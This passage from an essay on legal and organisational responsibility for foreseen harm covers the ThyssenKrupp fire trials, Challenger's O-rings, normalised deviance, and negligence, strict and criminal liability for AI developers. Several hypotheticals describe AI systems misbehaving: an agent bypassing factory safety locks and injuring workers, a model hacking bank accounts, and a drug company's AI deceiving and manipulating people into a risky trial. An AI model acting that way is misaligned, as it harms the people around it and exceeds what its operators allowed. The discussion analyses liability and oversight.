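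The managers had been warned repeatedly. In June 2006 a fire destroyed another of the group's plants, causing hundreds of millions of euros of damage. The group then made fire prevention a top priority and set aside extra money for it. Engineers working for the insurer Axa recommended an automatic system to detect and put out fires on the Turin line. The chief executive, Harald Espenhahn, postponed the investment, first to the next financial year and then until after the line had moved. Inspectors who visited after the fire found 116 irregularities, and the hydrants had too little pressure.

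Aimi (2017), in *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*, traces the case through the courts:

- 15 April 2011: the trial court convicted Espenhahn of voluntary homicide with *dolus eventualis* and sentenced him to 16 years and 6 months. It gave five other managers between 10 years and 10 months and 13 years and 6 months, for negligent homicide aggravated by having foreseen the deaths, among other offences.
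- 28 February 2013: the appeal court reduced Espenhahn's offence to negligent homicide, with the same aggravation, and his sentence to 10 years. The others received between 7 and 9 years.
- 24 April 2014: the Corte di Cassazione agreed that he had been negligent, but it annulled part of the judgment and sent the case back for new sentences.
- 13 May 2016: after another court had set terms of between 6 years and 8 months and 9 years and 8 months, the Corte di Cassazione rejected the managers' last appeals.

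All six managers were also guilty of deliberately omitting safety precautions. The courts therefore accepted that they had chosen to leave out a precaution, but ultimately concluded that they had not intended what happened to the workers. A company that decides against a second safeguard does so openly, so that choice is seldom in dispute. The argument is about whether, by accepting the risk, the company also accepted the harm.

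### Hoping for the best

The trial court thought that all the managers had hoped nothing would happen, but that only Espenhahn's hope was unreasonable. It reasoned that the others could rely on him to step in, whereas he had the final say and could rely on nobody above him in the company. The appeal court found neither part of this reasoning convincing.

Aimi (2014), in *Il dilemma del dolo eventuale*, reports that when the case reached the Corte di Cassazione, the court's president asked an enlarged panel to find the exact boundary between *dolus eventualis* and conscious negligence. In particular, the panel had to decide whether an unreasonable belief that the harm would not happen is enough to establish intent.

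The prosecutor argued that a person who goes ahead without any rational ground for confidence has accepted the risk, whatever he privately hopes. Espenhahn said that he had trusted his staff, but the most qualified workers had left, and the emergency plan required those who remained to fight fires themselves instead of escaping. The appeal court had found that he accepted only the risk of small fires. The prosecutor thought this made no sense in a plant full of oil, where a small fire could become a large one at any moment.

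The appeal court had applied a test named after the German jurist Reinhard Frank, under which a person accepted a harm if he would have done the same thing had he been certain it would follow. The prosecutor objected that this replaced the decision Espenhahn made with one he never faced. The test would also make *dolus eventualis* nearly impossible to prove in workplace safety cases, since hardly any manager would delay spending if he were certain that seven people would die as a result.

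The Corte di Cassazione upheld the finding of negligence. It preferred an account of *dolus eventualis* based on the will, according to Università di Macerata's *Dolo eventuale (quadro sinottico)*. The person must now have accepted the harm itself, not merely the risk of it, according to lecture slides from Università di Ferrara. Frank's question is one of several indicators. Another is how far the person's conduct departed from what the law required.

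This seems right about Espenhahn, who stood to gain nothing from a fire and could lose a great deal. But it gives managers an incentive to avoid thinking about the worst case, because they are then less likely to have accepted it. Giannini and Kwik mention another view, that the two states of mind differ in how grave a risk the person knew about. On that view, wishful thinking would be a weaker defence for someone who had been warned repeatedly.

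The factory's directors had a document predicting 200 injuries a year, so they would find it much harder than Espenhahn to say that they had hoped for the best. Frank's question is hardly hypothetical for them, since they were practically certain that people would be injured and went ahead. But the managers of the ambulance service would give the same answer, so the question alone can't separate criminals from people who run useful but dangerous services. A court still has to ask whether the defendants were allowed to take the risk.

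The Corte di Cassazione also held that the prosecution had not shown that the lack of an automatic fire system in Turin caused the disaster, because the system would not have been ready before the middle of 2009 even if the company had moved quickly. The managers were still guilty of homicide because they had been careless in many other ways. Aimi criticises the later courts for leaving the homicide sentences unchanged after the most prominent accusation had failed.

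### Whether jurors can tell the grades apart

American juries often have to decide whether somebody acted knowingly or recklessly. In a homicide case, that choice can decide between murder and manslaughter. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), by Francis Shen and colleagues, tested whether ordinary people can make this distinction. Participants read short stories in which a person caused harm. The person's state of mind varied across the Model Penal Code's four grades and a fifth, blameless case.

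People were good at separating purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions, but they did not reliably distinguish knowing conduct from reckless conduct. The Code's drafters had assumed that jurors could make that distinction, at least with proper instructions.

A later study by several of the same researchers, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), was more encouraging. It looked at knowledge of facts, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs, not of results. Across six experiments, people eligible for jury service applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters intended, with little or no training. They also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in cases where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. The two studies are compatible, since people may find it easier to judge whether a man knew what was in his briefcase than whether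 he was certain of a consequence.

If jurors have trouble telling knowledge from recklessness, the verdict on the factory's directors may depend on whether their lawyers can keep the jury focused on a single task rather than the yearly total. For most developers, the boundary between negligence and recklessness matters more, and people seem better at telling those two apart.

### Negligence claims against AI developers

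Most legal writing about AI developers concerns civil claims, where a victim has to show only that the developer was careless. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, although the developer could arguably have foreseen it. They think a court might well hold the developer liable under existing law if it failed to take reasonable precautions against such behaviour.

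Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, finds unpersuasive the defense that the AI system, not the developer, made the choice. A company that releases a volatile system without proper controls can be liable even if it didn't foresee exactly how the system would hurt someone, so long as it should have foreseen that general kind of harm.

Lawyers disagree more about how much care to demand. Choi writes that under the usual standard of reasonable care, a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but would not have to apply the latest research. He suggests that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better while experts still disagree about good practice. A developer would then be liable only if it departed from an established custom in the field, or did something obviously unacceptable.

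Customary care would be a lenient standard for a known failure mode. If every company that sold factory agents fitted only one safeguard, the standard might not require a second, even if it cost only $50,000 a year, unless a court thought the omission obviously unacceptable. This rule would have helped the tugboat's owners. It is easier to defend for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve than for a fault with a cheap remedy.

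Victims also have to prove causation, which can be hard, as the factory example shows. Choi explains that a plaintiff must prove the case to a likelihood of more than 50%. Everyone agrees that the second safeguard would have prevented 100 of the 200 injuries, but without further evidence, each worker can show only an even chance that it would have prevented theirs, so all 200 might lose. Detailed logs of the agent's actions could solve the problem by showing which bypasses the safeguard would have stopped, but the company controls those logs.

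In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil makes the more basic complaint that courts ask narrow questions about care. When a driver hits someone, they ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would examine how a developer tested its system but might never ask whether it should have released the system at all. He thinks a developer that does the standard testing and fine-tuning will therefore probably not be liable if someone gets round its safeguards and runs a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

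If Weil is right, negligence law has trouble with the case at issue here, in which a developer knows about a danger, follows normal industry practice, and goes ahead. Van der Merwe and his co-authors are more hopeful, but they stress that courts have decided very little about general-purpose AI.

### Strict liability and near misses

Weil's remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

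Suppose the second safeguard costs $8 million, and the agent earns the factory company $7 million a year before any payments to injured workers. Under negligence, the company can leave out the safeguard, pay nothing and keep the $7 million, even though the agent does $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $10 million and would lose $3 million a year, so it would stop using the agent. It would not buy the safeguard under either rule, because the safeguard costs $8 million and saves only $5 million. Strict liability therefore adds pressure on the decision Weil cares about, which is whether to use the system at all.

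Choi objects that strict liability encourages precautions only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost. Otherwise, it is only a penalty. This objection is fair for unknown faults, but a company that has already measured a fault and priced a remedy has the knowledge Choi worries developers lack. He also accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for release should prefer strict liability.

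Courts may not adopt it, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they usually don't apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Civil liability of any kind also fails to deter a company from causing more harm than it could pay for, because a company worth $10 billion loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one.

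To deal with disasters of that size, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, a drug company's AI system can't recruit enough people for a risky trial by honest means, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more harm. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

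Spreading the cost of an uninsurable catastrophe across near misses works only if near misses are common. If there were 1,000 for every such catastrophe, courts could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable loss, but with 10 they could cover one only 10 times larger. Weil admits that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve systems before release. Judges would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, with far weaker evidence than 10,000 factory tests provide.

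### Criminal charges before anyone is hurt

A negligence claim requires an injury. As Choi points out, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him. Many American states, however, make it a crime to endanger people recklessly even if nobody is hurt, so a prosecutor there who read the factory's forecast wouldn't have to wait for an injury.

In 2026 David Krueger, who had earlier objected to calling AI disasters accidents, asked whether laws against reckless endangerment already forbid companies from building AI systems that might escape control and kill large numbers of people. He answered "yes and no", noting that he isn't a lawyer. He thought shoddy work on a safety-critical system, such as building a bridge from poor materials, would clearly count as reckless endangerment, and that AI companies work in much this way. He also compared an AI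 system to a dangerous pet whose owner fails to restrain it.

Krueger had serious doubts about winning such a case, and people who knew more about the law than he did were also pessimistic. He thought American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people, and prefer to stop conduct that closely resembles something that already has. A getaway driver who takes an unwilling passenger on a car chase is endangering her, and a court would presumably treat a van or a boat the same way. It is much less clear what past conduct training a new AI system resembles.

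He suggested that prosecutors could start with deaths that existing AI systems have contributed to. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in planning a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. But a chatbot that helps someone plan a shooting poses a different danger from a system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, so a conviction over the chatbot might do little to address the other danger.

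The legal tests add two difficulties. A prosecutor could probably show that the companies' leaders were aware of a general risk. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But someone can sign a general warning without knowing that a particular release creates a substantial risk, and nobody has measured the chance of a catastrophe the way the factory measured its bypass rate. The companies would also argue that the benefits justified the risk, or that a more careless rival would have built the system anyway.

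New offences could be clearer than existing law. Giannini and Kwik compare proposals and laws from Singapore, France and the UK, some of which deal with self-driving cars. They include immunity for people who meet set conditions, and specific crimes for producers who mislead users about how a system works. A prosecutor can prove that a company concealed a test result without persuading a jury that the whole technology is too dangerous. Krueger still thought that a reckless endangerment case could be won under existing law, but only if the facts about AI and its risks were widely known and acknowledged.

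## The view that organisations drift into accepting danger

After a large disaster, a criminal court may find nobody who was reckless about the risk as a whole. Many people may each have accepted a small part of it without anyone deciding to accept all of it.

### Accidents that come from the whole system

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from the way a system fits together, not from one bad part or one careless person. He thought systems were prone to these accidents if they were both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, a failure in one part can affect another, seemingly unrelated part. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear power station has both features. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

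At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they misled trained people for more than two hours.

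Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he saw them as built into the system, however rare they are. Extra safety devices can't eliminate them, because each device adds new ways for the parts to interact. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Other researchers answered that aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers have run complex, fast-moving operations for years with few disasters. The dispute is hard to settle with evidence, because one theory can explain a near miss as luck and the other can explain it as defences that worked.

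If Perrow is right, the builder of a complex, tightly coupled system can foresee that it will fail some day, but not how. But the factory company can't use his theory as an excuse, because its own tests traced the injuries to a single fault. The theory would apply better to a factory where dozens of agents from different suppliers passed work to one another faster than anyone could follow.

### Drift towards the boundary

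In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how a system can become dangerous even though everyone in it is doing normal work. He pictured the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can handle beyond the second, and they lose control of a dangerous process beyond the third.

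Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures move working practice towards the safety boundary. People also vary their work a little from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Combined with these steady pressures, the random variation will probably take practice to the boundary eventually.

Backup safeguards make the drift harder to see. If one lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so the person who let it lapse sees no ill effect. How much one person can safely neglect therefore depends on what people in other departments have already neglected.

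Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. His diagram of the causes includes extra equipment fitted at the shipyard, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, pressure to leave on time, and a transfer to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own department, and none of them could see how all the decisions combined.

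Rasmussen thought that if the immediate cause had been absent, something else would probably have set off the accident later. He also doubted that stricter instructions would help much, since nobody follows every rule to the letter. Civil servants can even strike without stopping work by following all the rules. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the safety boundary lies and let them practise working near it.

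*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* used a computer simulation to reproduce the drift that Rasmussen had described. This shows that his account is coherent, but a simulation built from a theory can't show how often real organisations behave that way.

### Nine years of damaged O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

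The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back almost nine years:

- 1977: a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly at ignition, when Thiokol had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".
- November 1980: NASA classified the joint as having a backup seal. The same entry admitted that nobody knew whether the second ring would work if the first failed once pressure had built up.
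- November 1981: on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight.
- December 1982: Marshall accepted that there was no reliable backup and moved the joint to "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle.
- July 1985: after a flight had damaged a backup ring too, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

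Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Thiokol said the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Her paper *Theorizing disaster* (2004) describes a sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage and recorded it as a sign of possible danger. After they analysed it, NASA officially reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again, and its safe return became a precedent for accepting later damage.

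An organisation can move a long way like this without making a large decision. Suppose the factory company approves any new version of its agent that causes at most 25% more injuries than the last one. The first version causes 200 injuries a year. If each new version only just passes, then after eight updates the agent will cause

200 × 1.25^8 ≈ 1,190

injuries a year. No manager would have approved a sixfold increase, but each could truthfully say that the latest version was only slightly worse. A fixed limit of 250 injuries would have stopped the company at the second update.

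### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

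The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. A shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

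The shuttle's earlier successes couldn't support the managers' figure either. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68, although it redesigned the booster joint after the first loss.

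Feynman also objected to how NASA interpreted the damage. On a flight in January 1985, hot gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which one had failed in an experiment. Officials said this left "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed. Nobody fully understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could be confident that it wouldn't be three times deeper next time.

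He found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines as in its boosters. One early rule required two sample parts to run for twice the running time NASA wanted to certify. For some turbine blades, NASA eventually allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at that point. It then counted a blade as failed only if it had broken completely.

### The night before the launch

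The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The afternoon before, several Thiokol engineers became alarmed because their O-ring data came from much warmer conditions. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the calls that followed.

At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, took this as advice to delay the launch and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to tell Aldrich.

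A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, said he had felt comfortable flying within the range of conditions they had data for, but this launch would be far outside it. Managers at Marshall challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the engineers' recommendation.

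The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the call. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the six waivers or that Thiokol had first advised against the launch. The Commission thought these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

### Why Vaughan thinks nobody broke the rules

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" the joints were hazardous and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission's report suggested that they had broken NASA's own rules to keep to the schedule.

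Vaughan at first accepted this. She was looking for an example of misconduct by an organisation not run for profit, and she closely studied three of the most controversial alleged violations. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and spent years studying the archive, which contained over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interviews by government investigators.

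The waivers looked worst to outsiders. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra technical review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA document from 1981 explained that some risk would always remain in such an experimental vehicle, and that engineers had to decide before each flight whether it was acceptable. Ordinary safety standards use the same idea of residual risk.

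Vaughan also found that engineers and managers had mostly agreed with each other until the night before the launch. The engineers who opposed the launch had prepared the earlier charts that classed the damage as acceptable. Boisjoly had warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, but the word was also the official label for a category of failure that covered more than 700 parts, so his readers found it less alarming than the Commission did.

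She gives three reasons why nobody stopped the process. First, each decision to accept some damage set the standard for the next. Second, Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget, so compromises between cost, schedule and safety seemed normal to engineers as well as managers. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster without a working parachute sank, which cost money, while damaged O-rings had no serious economic consequences. Third, information lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued all day over thick packets of charts, but the top level got two pages and ten minutes.

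In her view, even the launch decision was a mistake that came from conformity, not misconduct. The people on the call followed their usual procedures and relied on habits that had worked on earlier flights.

### What her critics answer

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) replied that following rules doesn't excuse anyone. He conceded Vaughan's point that middle managers technically had no obligation to report the argument over the O-rings to their superiors, but he thought any decent manager would have done so with seven lives at stake.

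Allinson also denied that the danger simply came with risky technology. NASA had chosen Thiokol mainly because it was the cheapest, although its proposal ranked last of four for design and development. NASA never told the crew about the O-rings, so they could not accept or refuse the risk. On the night before the launch, the engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, although the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe.

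He is less reliable on the details. He writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against the launch. Vaughan, who read interviews with all 34 participants, counts 15 working engineers. Seven of them opposed the launch and testified. The Commission did not call the engineers who favoured it.

Vaughan's evidence also has weak points. She says the Commission misrepresented Ray, who in 1977 called only the option of "no change" unacceptable. But the Commission also found a January 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by a branch chief, that called Thiokol's view of the joint's adequacy "completely unacceptable". In Vaughan's favour, Ray later helped change the joint, and she reports that he and Boisjoly both considered the risk acceptable before the eve of the launch.

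Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck. But Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the damage, not that they gambled with a risk they saw clearly. The two accounts are compatible, because Vaughan explains why the reasoning seemed sound to people at NASA despite the flaws Feynman identified.

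For most of the nine years, "negligent" probably describes the managers better than "reckless", since they seem to have believed that the risk was small. This is harder to say about the last night, when the managers on the call heard a specific warning, from the people who knew the joint best, about temperatures for which they had no flight data. Boisjoly, who had behaved differently from the managers in the same organisation that evening, told Vaughan that her book made everyone "sound like puppets".

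### Honest mistakes, bad habits and recklessness

Safety managers have to decide how to treat people in an organisation that may have drifted. If they punish every mistake, staff will hide problems. If they punish nothing, staff may stop taking care. Their compromise is "just culture". A widely used version, from the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, has a different response to each kind of conduct:

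- Human error: someone does something they didn't mean to do, such as pressing the wrong button. Managers should console them and improve the design.
- At-risk behaviour: someone chooses a dangerous shortcut without seeing the risk, or wrongly believes that it is justified. Managers should coach them and find out why the shortcut is attractive.
- Reckless behaviour: someone is reckless in roughly the *Model Penal Code*'s sense. Managers should discipline them.

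Normalised deviance mostly produces at-risk behaviour. On Vaughan's account, NASA's managers would have needed coaching, although after seven deaths that seems a feeble response.

The British psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), set out a series of steps for judging an individual:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
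2. Had the person taken drugs or alcohol without a medical reason? If so, this was substance abuse.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear, correct and workable, the person may have been reckless. If not, the organisation is at fault.
4. Would a similar person have done the same thing in the same situation? If not, and poor training or selection doesn't explain the difference, the person may have been negligent.
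5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Even then, the act was blameless if it passed the earlier steps, but the person may need more training.

European aviation law draws a similar line. Regulation 376/2014 requires people in aviation to report safety problems and generally protects them from punishment for what they report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second exception doesn't expressly require the person to have noticed the risk. A pilot who failed to think about an obvious danger might lose the protection, even though an English criminal court applying *R v G* could not call that pilot reckless.

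### The team that releases the factory agent

Suppose a manager at the factory company applies Reason's steps to the team that released the agent with one safeguard. The team meant to release the agent but not to injure anyone, and everyone was sober. If a clear and workable company rule forbade releasing any agent that could bypass a safety lock, the team knowingly broke it and may have been reckless.

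But perhaps the company allowed exceptions, and the team got one signed, as NASA's managers did. The manager then has to ask whether a similar team would have released the agent. If five other teams at the company have released products with known bypasses, the answer is yes, and a manager who follows the steps will find nobody at fault.

That can't be right for a release with 200 predicted injuries. Reason designed his steps mainly for people such as pilots and machine operators, who work under rules written by others. The fourth step compares a person with their peers, so it uses the wrong standard once the peers have drifted. It would work better if the manager asked what competent engineers outside the company would do, although this could also fail if the whole industry had drifted. The manager should also apply the steps to whoever approved the exceptions.

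Marx's categories depend more on what the team believed. If the second safeguard cost $8 million a year, the team might sincerely believe leaving it out was justified, and its mistake would be at-risk behaviour at worst. If the safeguard cost $50,000, it is hard to see how anyone who had read the forecast could believe that.

Whatever happens to the team, the company should protect the tester who found the bypass. If it punishes testers for bringing bad news, they may not write the next forecast.

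### When competitors set the pace

Drift can also begin outside an organisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They recommend a structural perspective, which means examining how technology changes the pressures on people and how those pressures shape the technology in turn. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow. In many situations, they argue, the risk would stay much the same even if one person behaved better.

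Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

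Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her inattention was a cause of the death, but punishing her did not address the decision to disable the brake.

The Uber case shows that competition can lead developers to cut safety, but not how often it does. Part of the pressure was internal, and competition can also encourage safety, since a crash may drive customers to a rival. The argument is stronger where a cautious developer loses its market before a careless one has its first serious accident. Governments can change these incentives within a country through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no comparable authority exists between countries, so a military commander may feel forced to use an unreliable autonomous weapon because an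 enemy has a faster one.

### Who answers for a decision nobody made

Allinson's deepest objection is that explanations like Vaughan's leave nobody responsible. If culture made the launch almost inevitable, blaming the managers seems pointless. Krueger similarly worried that developers escape blame when people say "accident".

But explaining a decision doesn't excuse it. A manager who grew used to O-ring damage could still have asked why the limit kept moving. Under Vaughan's explanation, other people might also be at fault, such as the senior officials who cut safety staff and accepted ten-minute reviews.

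*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* argues that once deviance seems normal, threats of punishment no longer deter it, because people don't think they are doing anything wrong. This is a good argument against relying on threats to front-line engineers, but a weaker one against penalties for the company, whose directors can pay for independent reviews and set fixed limits before anyone drifts into accepting danger.

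The law has several ways to hold an organisation responsible, one of which is to add up what its employees know. Suppose nobody at the factory company had written the forecast. The testers knew how often the agent caused an injury, and the sales staff knew how many tasks it would perform, but nobody multiplied the two. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court held that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. On that approach, the company knew about the 200 injuries. But this doesn't make it reckless in the ordinary sense, because nobody was in a position to weigh the whole risk and disregard it. The split in knowledge is better evidence that the company was negligent in keeping the two facts apart.

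Directors also have a duty to find out. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Another Delaware court allowed a similar claim over the 737 MAX in 2021. The directors owe this duty to the company, though, so any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people it hurt.

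Criminal law was slower to deal with drift. After the Zeebrugge disaster, prosecutors charged the ferry's owner with manslaughter. At the time, an English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to represent it was personally guilty. The judge refused to combine several people's failings, and in 1990 he directed the jury to acquit. Large companies were harder to convict than small ones under this rule because they divided their decisions among more people.

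The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that obstacle in the UK. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. They can therefore treat normalised deviance as evidence of the organisation's guilt, even if it makes individual employees less blameworthy.

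The Act covers only deaths, so a British prosecutor would need other laws for the factory's non-fatal injuries.

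## What counts as having foreseen the harm

The factory company wrote down a forecast of 200 injuries, so nobody can dispute that it foresaw them. Real developers rarely leave such clear evidence. They may have read a worrying paper, heard about a rival's problems or noticed something odd in their own logs. The four views disagree about how much of this counts as foresight.

### Four grades of warning

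Warnings differ in how closely they match the harm that later happens. From the least specific to the most, the factory company might have had:

1. A general published argument. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that a robot might break a vase because it could then clean faster.
2. A failure in another laboratory's system, such as a rival's report that its own agent bypasses safety locks.
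3. A measured rate in its own tests, such as 2 bypasses in every 10,000 tasks.
4. An earlier incident of the same kind, such as a worker who broke an arm last year after the same agent bypassed a lock.

A developer can learn what to look for from a general argument, but the argument can't show that a particular system has the fault. An argument that applies to every capable AI system also gives no reason to hold back one release rather than another. A rival's failure shows that the fault occurs in practice. The developer can still say that it trained its own agent differently, but that is a good answer only if it has some reason to think the difference matters.

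A company that has measured the rate in its own tests no longer has that excuse, but the tests may not resemble a working factory. For example, the agent may bypass locks only when nobody is nearby. An injury shows that the fault can hurt someone in practice, but one injury is poor evidence of how often that happens. If a single worker gets hurt in the first million tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 injuries per million tasks. A company with both a test rate and an injury on record knows much more about the risk than a company with only one of them.

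Repairs also affect how much warning an earlier incident gives of later ones. If the company replaced the lock after the injury, its directors could reasonably expect fewer injuries only if the lock was the problem, because an agent that searches for ways round locks may find a way round the new one.

### What each view would accept

| | Published argument | Another laboratory's failure | Rate in own tests | Earlier incident |
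|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Reason to look for the hazard | Reason to log the hazard | Basis for estimating the risk | Reason to revise the estimate |
| Rejecting the word "accident" | Enough, on Krueger's version | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Law of recklessness | Only if the decision-makers thought it applied to their system | Same condition, but easier to meet | Usually enough | Usually enough, unless they believed they had fixed the fault |
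| Organisational drift | Staff can dismiss it as theory | Staff can dismiss it as a rival's problem | Staff may reclassify it as acceptable | Survival may become a reason to carry on |

Safety engineers call a loss an accident whether or not anyone foresaw it, but they need to know whether it was foreseen to decide what to do next. Leveson's standard covers losses that are "easily knowable" as well as known, so a published argument that a loss could happen is enough to oblige a developer to investigate.

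Krueger's standard for foreseeing a harm is the easiest to meet, since he doesn't excuse a developer for failing to predict the particular way a system fails. But if a general warning is always enough, then since at least 2016 developers have foreseen nearly every harm a misaligned system could cause, and a developer who tested carefully for two years has foreseen those harms just as much as one who did no testing.

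A paper that no decision-maker read can't show recklessness, though it may support a claim of negligence.

The most specific warnings don't always worry people the most. The damaged O-rings in NASA's shuttle boosters were a warning of this kind, but staff grew used to the damage.

A sensible rule would treat a general argument that a system could cause harm as a reason to test it. A measured rate of that harm, or an earlier incident left unrepaired, would count as having foreseen it. Another laboratory's failure falls between the two, and should count for more the more similar the two laboratories' systems are.

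### How closely a warning has to match

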